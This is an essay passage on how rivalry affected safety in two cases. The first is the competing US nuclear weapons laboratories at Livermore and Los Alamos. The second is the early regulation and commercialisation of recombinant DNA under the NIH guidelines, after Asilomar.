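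Tom Ramos (2020), in *The Second Weapons Lab*, also doubts that Teller brought about the second laboratory alone. Some historians have treated Teller's March 1952 briefing of the Secretary of Defense as the cause, because the AEC agreed to the laboratory soon afterwards. Ramos asked how a physicist in Chicago got such a meeting, and credits David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, who brought Teller onto the Air Force's science board and helped to arrange the briefing. Ramos also thinks Griggs and Lawrence were in touch about the hydrogen bomb, but knows of no record that they discussed it.

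Hacker was Livermore's own historian, and both accounts flatter Lawrence, whose name the laboratory now carries. But their central claim, that several powerful people wanted a second laboratory for different reasons, fits the dates and the testimony. According to Ramos, the armed services were asking Los Alamos for more than it could deliver. The Air Force wanted very large bombs, the Army and Navy wanted small ones, and the Air Force had already tried to set up a laboratory near Chicago. The country might therefore have had a second laboratory even if Teller and Los Alamos had stayed on good terms, though probably somewhere else and with a different character.

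The Livermore laboratory opened in September 1952 with 123 employees, about 50 of whom were still at Berkeley, and a projected budget of $600,000. York had planned for it mainly to support tests by Los Alamos. Teller suspected that the AEC was only pretending to have a second weapons laboratory to satisfy the Pentagon. He threatened to quit unless Livermore could design its own hydrogen bombs, and Dean agreed.

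### Competition without a market

The AEC, and later the Department of Energy, funded both laboratories, the University of California managed both, and the armed forces were their only customer. A laboratory that lost a contest stayed open, and nobody at either one owned shares that would become worthless if the other succeeded.

Livermore's first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, failed, and scientists at Los Alamos were gleeful. A new company whose first products all failed would probably have closed, but by 1954 Livermore had well over 1,000 staff and a budget of $14 million, double that of the previous year. Its designs began to succeed by 1955.

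The AEC expected Livermore not to compete with Los Alamos for staff or scarce materials, and not to copy its designs. *Warhead politics* (Francis, 1995), a thesis, lists this informal rule among the reasons why two laboratories with essentially the same mission developed different approaches. The others were military demand, support for competition in Congress and Livermore's position as the "second lab". In a commercial field, founders who leave tend to copy most of what their old employer does. The government had told Livermore not to, and its different approach made its second opinion worth having.

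The rivalry was bitter. Bartman (2023), *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, an article in a Los Alamos magazine, quotes a Livermore scientist's joke from the late 1980s: "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." But the hostility was milder than the race models describe, because a warhead from the rival laboratory still served the country both worked for, and there would be another contest in a few years.

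### What the second laboratory caught

The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) is the fullest public assessment of the arrangement. It describes the founding of Livermore as a way to reduce risk, since a second team made groupthink and blind spots less likely. It counts more than 50 formal design competitions between the two laboratories during the Cold War. After a disappointing test, the laboratories shared the results so that they could find the flaw together, which few commercial rivals would do.

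The committee also concluded that safety and security features had "benefited significantly" from the competition in the later years of the Cold War. One example was a new chemical explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. Another was better protection against accidental detonation. Sandia, a third laboratory, designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads. One of its two sites worked with Los Alamos and the other with Livermore, and competition between these teams helped to produce the improvement.

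The committee based these conclusions on discussions with laboratory experts and on its own members' experience, so they are largely the judgement of insiders. It also could not compare the two laboratories with a single one that had the same funding. Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb only about two months after Livermore opened, which casts doubt on Washington Monthly's report that the rivalry gave America the bomb sooner.

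The best-known error that one laboratory caught in the other's work concerned the X-ray laser, a proposed weapon that would have used a nuclear explosion in space to shoot down missiles. Livermore developed the idea and began testing it, and it became a prominent part of President Reagan's missile defence programme. Scientists at Los Alamos showed that it was infeasible.

Some people at Livermore also had doubts but had trouble getting them heard. In December 1983 Teller wrote to the president's science adviser that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. A year later he told the chief US arms negotiator that a single device the size of an executive desk might be able to shoot down the Soviet Union's entire land-based missile force. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, drafted letters to correct both claims. According to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a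 review by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send them. Woodruff did not, but he was able to give the adviser and the negotiator his views in person. He gave up his post in October 1985 and later accused Batzel of downgrading him to an entry-level job, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987).

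The GAO found that Livermore's official presentations, including some of Woodruff's, had made claims similar to most of those he objected to, and that Livermore scientists disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. According to The Scientist, a congressman demanded that the GAO retract these findings, and it refused. The University of California called the dispute a valid difference of opinion.

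Whoever was right about the letters, Batzel could discourage his own staff from sending a correction but had no such authority over Los Alamos. The strongest reason to want a second laboratory is that a rival with a different director has less to lose by dissenting than someone who depends on the director for a job. But the two laboratories were not fully independent, since they shared a manager and a source of money. In 1988 the Secretary of Energy, who controlled that money, warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*).

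Journalists were also part of the check. After a press report that faulty instruments had produced inaccurate measurements of the laser, members of Congress questioned the Department of Energy. The department denied that there was a design flaw but conceded that the accuracy of the measurements had been an open scientific question, and it reconfigured its test equipment (GAO, *SDI Program*, 1986). Rivalry makes this kind of scrutiny easier. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies the weapons laboratories, told Washington Monthly that the best way to learn what was wrong with a project at one laboratory was to ask people at the other.

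The error in the X-ray laser case was about whether a weapon would work, and the main harm it threatened was wasted money and bad strategy. The case shows that a rival laboratory can expose an exaggerated claim. Evidence that rivalry made weapons less likely to cause accidents has to come from the weapons themselves.

### What the contests rewarded

In 1956 Teller told a naval conference that within five years Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine-launched missile. The warhead would have to be less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon of that power. The Navy deployed the first missiles with Livermore's warhead in 1960. This success set the pattern for much of the competition that followed. The National Academies' committee praised both laboratories for making weapons smaller and lighter, and noted that smaller size was a particular priority in the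 contest to design the W88, a submarine warhead of the 1980s.

The armed forces set the criteria for the competition between the laboratories. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) ranked the priorities for a new warhead as nuclear safety, meaning protection against an accidental nuclear explosion, then size and weight, then protection against scattering plutonium. When two requirements conflicted, designers had to favour the higher one. Two laboratories working from the same list would both be inclined to make a warhead smaller before making it less likely to scatter plutonium.

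Warheads contain ordinary chemical explosive, and if a fire or a crash sets it off, it can spread radioactive plutonium over a wide area even without a nuclear explosion. This had already happened to American weapons. Miller and colleagues wrote that the safer explosive would not have detonated in those accidents.

In December 1990, a panel of three physicists reported to the House Armed Services Committee that only 25% of weapons had the safer explosive by the start of that year, although it had entered the stockpile in 1979. Their report, *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), also found that only 52% had the modern electrical system that prevents accidental arming, which Sandia had developed in 1972 and which began to enter the stockpile in 1977. The panel wrote that the country had for too long kept older weapons that failed safety criteria it had proclaimed in 1968.

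Some delay was unavoidable, since a warhead stays in service for about 20 years. If the military had replaced its weapons at a steady rate and put the safer explosive in every new one from 1979, about half of the stockpile would have had it by 1990. Only about a quarter did. The safer explosive is weaker, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes larger and heavier. Officials had judged that artillery shells and submarine missiles could not accommodate the extra size and weight.

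Drell and colleagues also described how slowly officials acted on known problems. People had raised concerns since 1974 about a missile on bombers standing ready on runways, where a fire might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Secretary of Defense took it off those bombers in June 1990, after the concern became public. The two laboratories competed throughout those 16 years, and their rivalry helped to produce safer technology, but neither had the authority to make the armed forces install it.

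### The choice made for the W88

The W88 was for the Trident II, a new submarine missile much larger than its predecessors. Designers could have used either explosive. In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee strongly recommended the safer one for all future nuclear weapons. In 1983 the departments of Defense and Energy agreed to use it in new weapons unless design or operational requirements dictated otherwise. That same year, officials chose the conventional explosive for the W88.

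They wanted the missile to fly its full range with eight warheads. According to Drell and colleagues, the safer explosive would have meant giving up one of three things:

- some of each warhead's power, by a modest amount
- perhaps 10% of the missile's range, which would have left fewer targets within reach or less ocean for the submarines to hide in
- one of the eight warheads

The officials also judged that the safer explosive would barely improve safety in this case, because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. Bombers used airfields, where a crash or a fuel fire was more likely.

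The written safety standard was strict, but it allowed an exception, and officials used it for the W88, one of the most important new weapons of the decade. Drell and colleagues were uneasy about this because the W88 sat close to a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate, so an accident during loading might set off the explosive in the warheads. A less dangerous fuel would have reduced the missile's maximum range by less than 4%. They said the country lacked the data for a credible safety analysis, though they did not conclude that the design was unsafe. A factory shutdown had interrupted production, and they asked for a review during that time of whether to continue production or redesign the missile.

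Los Alamos had designed the W88, so a review by its rival might have helped. According to Washington Monthly, Livermore scientists reviewed the design at the end of the Cold War, concluded that it was unsafe and advised against building it. The magazine adds that they were wrong, and that people at Los Alamos took the review as an insult. Any such check will sometimes raise false alarms, and delaying a warhead does much less harm than an accident. But people can easily dismiss a competitor's warning as rivalry, whether or not it is correct.

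By then the main decision was several years old. The two laboratories had been competing under requirements that favoured a small, powerful warhead, and a Livermore design that met them would have required the same three sacrifices.

### The two safety records

Miller and colleagues listed every weapon design that had entered the stockpile since 1958 and later needed a nuclear test to find or fix a problem. Their list made it possible to compare the two laboratories directly.

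| | Livermore | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 | 16 | 25 |
| Designs that needed later nuclear tests | 6 (38%) | 9 (36%) |
| The same, leaving out two doubtful cases | 5 (31%) | 8 (32%) |
| Designs whose later tests concerned accidental detonation | 2 | 7 |

One doubtful case is a Livermore weapon that the military knowingly accepted with less capability than it had asked for. The other is a Los Alamos warhead whose fault came to light just before deployment. The laboratories' shares of faulty designs are almost identical with or without these two cases. Just one more faulty design would give either laboratory the worse record.

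Los Alamos's record on accidental detonation looks worse than Livermore's, but seven of its nine cases were warheads that entered service by 1964, when designers were still learning how to prevent such accidents and a moratorium from 1958 to 1961 had kept them from testing. Designers replaced the explosive meant for one warhead after two explosions at Los Alamos in 1959 killed six people and showed that it was unexpectedly easy to set off. Livermore's problems were not all old either, and in 1987 one concern about accidental detonation was so recent that the weapon could not be named.

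These counts have a serious weakness because they include only the problems that people found, so a laboratory that looked harder would have a longer list. Miller, Brown and Alonso were managers in Livermore's weapons programme, and they were writing to persuade Congress that nuclear tests had to continue. Members of Congress had asked for a study by Ray Kidder, another Livermore physicist, and the laboratory's director commissioned their report alongside it. Each faulty weapon that a test had exposed strengthened the case for continued testing, which is a reason to treat the totals as high estimates. The same incentive applied to faults at both laboratories, so it affects the comparison between them less.

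The older, more cautious Los Alamos and the newer, more daring Livermore ended up with about the same rate of faults. This counts against the idea, suggested by each side's view of the other, that one had a much better safety culture. It does not show that competition failed, because each laboratory might have made more mistakes without a rival, and there is no period after 1958 with only one laboratory for comparison.

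Most of the checking also came from nuclear tests, not from the rival laboratory. Miller and colleagues attributed the discovery of three-quarters of these problems to nuclear testing. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and designers found out they were wrong when a device exploded with less force than expected. The National Academies' committee found that the laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally during the testing years than they did later, and mostly after a test had failed.

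### When a second check makes people careless

In Bendor's example, each brake circuit works as well as it would alone, but people may not work as well when others back them up. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11 could make the sites less secure, and gave three ways extra safeguards can backfire.

In a **common-mode error**, one fault disables every safeguard at once, and an extra component can itself cause that fault. Sagan illustrated this with aircraft engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too, for example by starting a fire. Suppose for simplicity that each engine has a 10% chance of failing. A plane with one engine then has a 10% chance of disaster. With two engines the chance falls to about 8%, because one can usually replace the other, but with three it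 rises to about 12%, because there are more engines that could destroy the others.

A second weapons laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, but it also adds risk, because it handles explosives and plutonium and puts more kinds of weapon into service. The two laboratories also shared some of the conditions that led to mistakes. They had one customer with one list of priorities, and until the late 1980s they lacked computers fast enough to simulate a nuclear accident in three dimensions. Drell and colleagues wrote that the simpler simulations had been inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that the new ones showed a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosion in some warheads than anybody had believed. Because both laboratories had relied on the simpler simulations, having two gave little protection against these errors.

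People take less care when they believe somebody else will catch their mistakes, a tendency called social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected this in the case of Genesis, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 2004, apparently because its switches were upside down. Norman had no direct evidence that the reviewers had relied on one another, but the case shows that reviews involving more than 100 people can miss a simple error.

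**Overcompensation.** A new safeguard can persuade people that they can safely take a greater risk. Sagan interpreted the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in the booster rocket from working. Their managers wanted to postpone the launch, then changed their minds when an official reminded them of a second seal behind the first. The cold affected both seals. Sagan's interpretation does not rule out other explanations, such as pressure to launch on schedule or NASA's gradual acceptance of small departures from what its engineers had expected.

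The W88 decision resembles overcompensation more than shirking. Officials used one safeguard, the isolation of the Navy's bases, to justify doing without another, the safer explosive. There is no comparable evidence that designers at Los Alamos or Livermore relaxed because they expected the other laboratory to find their errors. During the testing years they had little reason to, because they seldom reviewed one another's work and knew that a test would expose a bad design. Sagan was also writing about guards who share one task, whereas two laboratories with competing designs have more incentive to find fault with each other's work. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system that keeps adding guards and found support for only two of Sagan's three mechanisms.

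The argument applies better to the laboratories today. Since testing ended in 1992, they have reviewed each other's weapons every year, and each uses the other's comments in its annual assessment of its own warheads. According to Bartman, they share a supercomputer but try to stay independent by writing separate programs to simulate nuclear explosions and comparing the answers. Mark Herrmann, who directs weapons physics at Livermore, called this a deliberate choice. It protects against an error in one program but not against a false assumption in both, and the laboratories no longer run full nuclear tests that could expose such an assumption.

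## Recombinant DNA: rules that did not bind the new companies

One government paid for both weapons laboratories and could give them the same orders, but no one had that authority over the scientists who invented genetic engineering in the early 1970s. They drew up their own safety rules, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of their research, turned into guidelines in June 1976. Two months earlier, one of the inventors had co-founded a company that the guidelines did not bind.

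### The experiment that stopped and the ones that went ahead

Gene cloning copies a piece of DNA by putting it into a cell that multiplies. A researcher cuts one organism's DNA into fragments with an enzyme, then uses the same enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. The cut ends match, so the fragments and plasmids join when mixed. The researcher puts this recombinant DNA into bacteria and selects one that carries the wanted fragment. Its descendants, which all carry the fragment too, form a clone. If the bacteria can read the new gene, they may also make the protein it codes for, such as insulin.

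In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Researchers knew that SV40 caused tumours in hamsters. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course, its teacher, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer-causing genes among people. Laboratories took few precautions at the time. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH during most of the dispute that followed, described in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) how researchers handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as protection.

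Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Mertz, who already worried that genetic engineering might one day be used on people, told Berg she would not continue. Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found that an enzyme called EcoRI left matching ends on any DNA it cut, which made joining DNA easy. She made recombinant molecules that might have let her clone a gene before anyone else, then sterilised them. After her doctorate she moved to England and worked on other things.

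Stanley Cohen, who worked down the corridor from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned bacterial genes with EcoRI in March 1973. They avoided tumour viruses, but their plasmid made bacteria resistant to an antibiotic, which was a separate hazard. That summer John Morrow, another of Berg's students, joined them to clone frog DNA and did not tell Berg until it was done. Berg was upset because his group had lost its lead. In *DNA cloning*, Cohen (2013) instead stresses the conversation in which he and Boyer planned their collaboration, and points out that three groups reported the matching ends in the same month. On either account, Berg's restraint left others to clone genes first, with less worrying DNA.

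### A moratorium and a patent

Boyer's announcement of the results at a conference in June 1973 alarmed some of the audience, and the meeting's leaders wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics they did not already resist, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids. They also urged caution with other animal DNA, and proposed an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this moratorium as universally observed. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan wrote that he knew of no violation.

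Cohen had meanwhile begun to patent the technique. Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office, proposed a patent after reading a newspaper article in May 1974 about using bacteria to make drugs. Cohen hesitated, then agreed that universities should not leave all the profit to industry. He signed a description of the invention a month before the letter appeared, and Stanford applied for a patent in November, shortly before the legal deadline. The application did not break the moratorium, which covered only certain experiments, but it meant that two of the people asking colleagues to hold back were also seeking to patent the method those colleagues would need.

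Stanford's patent attorney asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors to sign away any claim as inventors. Morrow and Robert Helling, a co-author of the first cloning paper, refused. In January 1975 Morrow asked Cohen and Boyer why he was not an inventor and how they could patent work that NIH had mostly paid for, and insisted that other scientists be free to use the technique. Helling replied to the attorney that even the narrowest list of inventors had to include himself, Morrow, Davis and Mertz.

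Morrow disputed credit and also objected to private control of publicly funded research, and his letter does not show which mattered more to him. Cohen argued in his defence that he would gain nothing personally and that the money should go to a university rather than to businesses. Reimers, reporting on talks with Stanford's biochemists, told an administrator that the problem was how scientists saw Stanford's motives in filing a patent while advising others to "go slow".

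The meeting proposed in the letter took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 people. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would disrupt the talks on safety, and most participants seem not to have known about the patent. Helling knew about it and recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it with him there. According to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article in the history magazine *Distillations*, the talks had stalled until the last night, when lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. The organisers then worked late on a scheme that matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and nearly everyone accepted it the next morning.

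In March 1975 the patent office provisionally accepted most of the claims to the process. In April 1976 Boyer and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded Genentech to make drugs by gene cloning. Boyer kept his UCSF laboratory instead of resigning, as the founders of a breakaway do, and Genentech's first $100,000 of venture capital paid for insulin research there. Cohen stayed out of Genentech and advised another company, Cetus. The people who had started the field now included a student who had given up the work, a professor with reservations about patents, a patent holder and a company founder.

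### Whom the guidelines covered

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned some experiments and set two kinds of precautions for the rest. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment limited which bacteria researchers could use, and its middle level required a weakened strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

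That protection depends on the size of the spill. A dense culture holds about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so a spilled millilitre would leave about ten survivors, and a spilled 1,000-litre factory tank would leave about ten million. The first guidelines were for laboratories, but companies would later need to work at the larger scale.

In its draft environmental impact study, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), NIH called the hazards entirely speculative but conceded that its confidence in the guidelines rested essentially on scientists' judgement. It said the guidelines governed the researchers it supported, and it hoped to influence everyone else by example. Johnson's briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), reports that other federal agencies then agreed to impose the guidelines on the researchers they funded. No federal law applied them to privately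 funded work.

NIH could penalize scientists by delaying or ending their grants, but it could not do this to companies that had none. It held up Charles Thomas's recombinant DNA grants at Harvard for five months while it investigated what turned out to be mainly a missing document. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy, and NIH ended several of his grants.

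Before the guidelines came out, some objectors warned during public comment on the NIH draft that it would not cover research done without government money. Others thought that too many experiments would go ahead before anybody knew the risks, or wanted the public to have more say. In 1977 the Coalition for Responsible Genetics, whose supporters included environmentalists and prominent scientists, argued that commercial interests would undermine the guidelines because private work lay outside them. Protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum that March carried a sign demanding "public debate before private profit".

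Congress did not close the gap. By 1978 its members had introduced 16 bills, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy to have a commission made up mostly of non-scientists license laboratories. Two major bills got through committee, but neither came to a vote of the full House or Senate. A 1980 bill that would only have required companies to tell the government about their work also failed. Berg and Cohen opposed legislative control, and other scientists lobbied hard against it. Cook-Deegan also attributes the bills' failure to a growing belief that the danger was low, to NIH's decision to add non-scientists to its committee, and to early successes such as the cloning of the rat insulin gene.

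A city could regulate the research without controlling any grants. After Harvard planned a containment laboratory in 1976, the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-risk work for three months and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and on its advice the city wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. Other towns debated similar measures, but each local law applied only within that town's borders.

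### The race to clone insulin

Diabetics needed a steady supply of insulin, which drug companies extracted from the pancreases of cattle and pigs. Three groups raced to make bacteria produce it: William Rutter and Howard Goodman's laboratories at UCSF, Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, and Genentech with chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human gene, and very few existed in the world.

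Rutter and Goodman's groups began with the rat gene. In January 1977 NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the NIH director still had to certify it. News of the approval went by telephone from a conference in Miami to Boyer's laboratory and from there to Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for only six months. Ullrich started work before the director had certified the plasmid, and his colleague Peter Seeburg made the same mistake with another gene.

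On 4 February members of the group learned that NIH had not certified pBR322. They kept working with the clones they already had until early March, when they had the insulin gene. Rutter then telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director, and later testified that he had meant to convey the facts without creating a need to disclose them formally. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. In May UCSF announced that its researchers had cloned the gene with a different plasmid, which NIH had certified on 18 April.

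The journal *Science* made the breach public in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reports that scientists in the field were surprised at how fast the California group had finished, since a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young researchers racing for the gene, it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

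The extent to which money was to blame became clear only in the 1990s, when the University of California sued the drug company Eli Lilly over the patent on this work. In the 1995 judgment, which Cook-Deegan reprints, the judge found that the first use of pBR322 was not necessarily deliberate, but that the researchers knowingly broke the rules after 4 February. The judge also found that the published results came from the uncertified plasmid, although UCSF had reported using the certified one. On 9 March, about a week after NIH had confirmed to him that pBR322 was uncertified, Goodman telephoned Lilly. By 15 March he was also negotiating with Genentech, and his note of a call to the company included the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

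Rutter had told a Senate subcommittee in 1977 that commercial interests did not spur the experiments. The judge concluded that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results. Lilly's interest in defeating the patent weakens this evidence a little, as does its choice of Gilbert, one of UCSF's rivals in the race, as expert witness on where the data came from. In 1997 an appeals court reversed the ruling that the breach made the patent unenforceable, because the choice of plasmid would not have mattered to a patent examiner. But the court did not clear the researchers, and remarked that they appeared to have used pBR322.

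Commerce probably did not cause the original mistake. Scientists were already racing one another to be first, and the difference between "approved" and "certified" was easy to miss in a telephone call. The prospect of a deal helps explain why they kept the results and said nothing about the mistake.

The silence may have had consequences beyond UCSF. Congress was debating its bills that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have led to stricter legislation. A law that covered everyone would also have covered Genentech. But Cook-Deegan also thinks a rigid law would have been a serious error, and the breach seems to have endangered nobody. Tests in May 1977 showed that pBR322, the plasmid the researchers had used in the breach, was among the safest systems available when carried in weakened bacteria, and safer than the plasmid UCSF switched to.

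Gilbert obeyed the containment rules, although this made his work considerably harder. His group went to a P4 laboratory in Britain to clone the human gene but ended up with only rat genes. The strict rules led the group to work abroad, but in a laboratory that met them.

Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 Genentech arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at City of Hope to build an insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. They first tried the method on a smaller hormone, somatostatin, and announced in December 1977 that it had worked. By September 1978 the team had bacteria making human insulin, and Lilly signed a contract with Genentech. Riggs later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA had influenced the change of plan.

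Yi writes that the synthetic gene "bypassed" the NIH guidelines, but it probably escaped only their strictest and most expensive containment requirement. NIH feared that unknown fragments of animal DNA might include a hidden tumour virus, and a gene that chemists had assembled letter by letter had no unknown parts. The researchers still had to join the gene to a plasmid and grow it in bacteria, which was the procedure NIH was regulating.

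Genentech worked hard to get round guidelines that did not legally bind it, because it was less free to ignore them than its legal status suggests. Its early insulin work took place in Boyer's university laboratory, where the rules applied to federally funded research, and the UCSF breach soon showed how much trouble a violation could bring. The rules therefore pushed the company towards a method with less of the hazard that people feared. That method also won the race, although race models assume that precautions slow a team down. Yi thinks that somebody else might have won without Asilomar.

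### What companies did voluntarily

According to Johnson, most companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily, though they were under some pressure to do so. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a government document, concedes that no statute allowed the government to make privately funded laboratories comply. The government offered faster handling of patent applications to those who certified that they had complied "in whole or in part", so applicants could benefit without full compliance.

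By 1980 companies wanted to grow recombinant bacteria in large quantities. Lilly began work on its product before there were any federal guidelines for production on that scale, according to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), a review in *Science*. NIH's committee then wrote guidelines, and Genentech and Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals for it to review, as LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, describes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. For the first time, members had to decide whether to meet in private to protect company secrets. Fredrickson was pleased that the arrangement had helped to prevent delays between laboratory and factory, so the companies benefited too.

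Voluntary review is better evidence of care than a promise, because outsiders saw the plans, but it covers only what companies chose to submit. The known breaches, at UCSF and by Cline, happened at universities bound by the guidelines, but this doesn't show that companies behaved better. Universities had biosafety committees and a duty to report, yet the UCSF breach stayed out of public view for about six months, until a journalist asked. A similar breach at a private company could easily have stayed hidden for good. The guidelines published by NIH (1994) still had a separate section on voluntary compliance.

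Stanford's patent licences could have been another way to bind private companies, which NIH could not regulate. When scientists challenged Cohen about the patent at a symposium in June 1976, he answered that Stanford would require companies that licensed the technique to follow the NIH guidelines. A company that refused would lose its right to use the method.

The patent came too late to enforce the safety rules. The patent office did not issue it until December 1980, so Stanford had no licences to withdraw during the insulin race, and by then NIH was already relaxing the rules. Yi finds little evidence that the patent effectively regulated the technology. Stanford would also have lost income by withdrawing a licence, and its partner in the patent was the University of California, whose own researchers had broken the rules. Reimers himself had told NIH in 1974 that the main safeguard was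 the responsible conduct of scientists, not patent rights. The patents did make money, and NHGRI, the US genome research institute, puts the royalties at more than $100 million, from over 200 licensees.

### Whether evidence or money loosened the rules

NIH loosened the guidelines in steps over four years, as Johnson's chronology shows.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Revised guidelines, with a procedure for changing them again |
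| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other bacteria and cells, and less reporting to NIH |
| July 1981 | Exemption for most work with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Remaining rules simplified, but still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

In the same years, Genentech made insulin, the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms, and Congress encouraged universities to patent federally funded research. Yi argues that the campaigns for deregulation and private ownership grew stronger together and that both contributed to the looser rules. The people judging the risk also had something to gain. Roy Curtiss, a leading researcher, had warned NIH in 1976 that scientists who did these experiments might seem to have an interest in the rules they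 recommended.

But the evidence had also changed. Biologists showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, so the laboratory mixtures were less novel than people had thought. Tests confirmed that the weakened strains survived poorly. Researchers also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, that bacteria cannot remove, so a natural animal gene was unlikely to work in *E. coli* by accident. Years without a known accident would have been weak evidence alone, but these findings explained why accidents were unlikely.

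The pressure to relax the rules did not come chiefly from people with companies or patents, which suggests that money was not the main cause. Maxine Singer, a government scientist who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, was complaining by early 1979 that NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly. James Watson, another signatory of the Berg letter, had wanted to end the moratorium even before Asilomar, when there was little evidence either way and no biotechnology boom. According to Walters, other industrial countries loosened their rules at about the same time, which suggests that their scientists were responding to the same findings, though these countries may also have feared losing business to the Americans.

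In 1981 David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the NIH guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. After nearly a year of argument, NIH's committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for NIH-funded institutions and kept advance review for certain experiments.

Companies had less to gain than universities from looser guidelines because no federal law required them to follow the guidelines, though relaxation did make voluntary compliance easier. Commercial interests therefore explain the secrecy, the disputes over credit and perhaps the failure to extend the rules to private work better than they explain the relaxation. There is no sign that safety outcomes worsened after the rules were relaxed. The earlier caution was still reasonable, because nobody in 1975 could have known what the later experiments would find. Walters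 estimates that this caution delayed research by two or three years at most.

The gap in the guidelines' coverage did no known damage, partly because the hazard turned out to be small, so this case is a poor test of how much the gap mattered. If recombinant bacteria had been as dangerous as Pollack feared, a company outside the guidelines could have done great harm, and the country would have been relying on that company's good will to prevent it.

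### What Asilomar left out

Some critics objected less to the estimate of the danger than to who was making it and which dangers it covered. When Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference, he ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose teaching had influenced Mertz. Signer wanted to discuss eugenics and who would control the research, and they did not invite him. He belonged to a branch of Science for the People, a group of radical scientists who believed that scientists alone should not decide who would benefit from the technology and who would bear its risks.

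Alex Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke at Asilomar, told the participants that they were not competent to weigh risks against benefits because that was "a social decision". One scientist who attended later regretted that the meeting did little or nothing about the effect of big business on universities and society. On American television in 1977, Signer argued that the issue was whether to do the work at all. Berg, sitting beside him, dismissed such arguments as facetious, according to Distillations.

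The organisers kept the agenda narrow because they had only three and a half days to settle the rules for a technique already in use, and they nearly failed to do so. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that people often cite the meeting as an example of how scientists can regulate themselves. But the participants did not address whether private owners would follow the rules, which was a safety question as well as a commercial one. The patent application was already three months old, and the guidelines that grew out of the meeting did not settle the question either.

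## Open-source forks and software security

Open-source programmers could hardly hide a breach of their own rules for months, as the UCSF insulin researchers did, because anybody can read their code and see who changed it and when. If they fall out and one group forks the project, outsiders can compare the two versions and see which side fixed a mistake first. The mistakes that matter most for safety are security flaws, which let an attacker steal data, crash a program or take over a computer.

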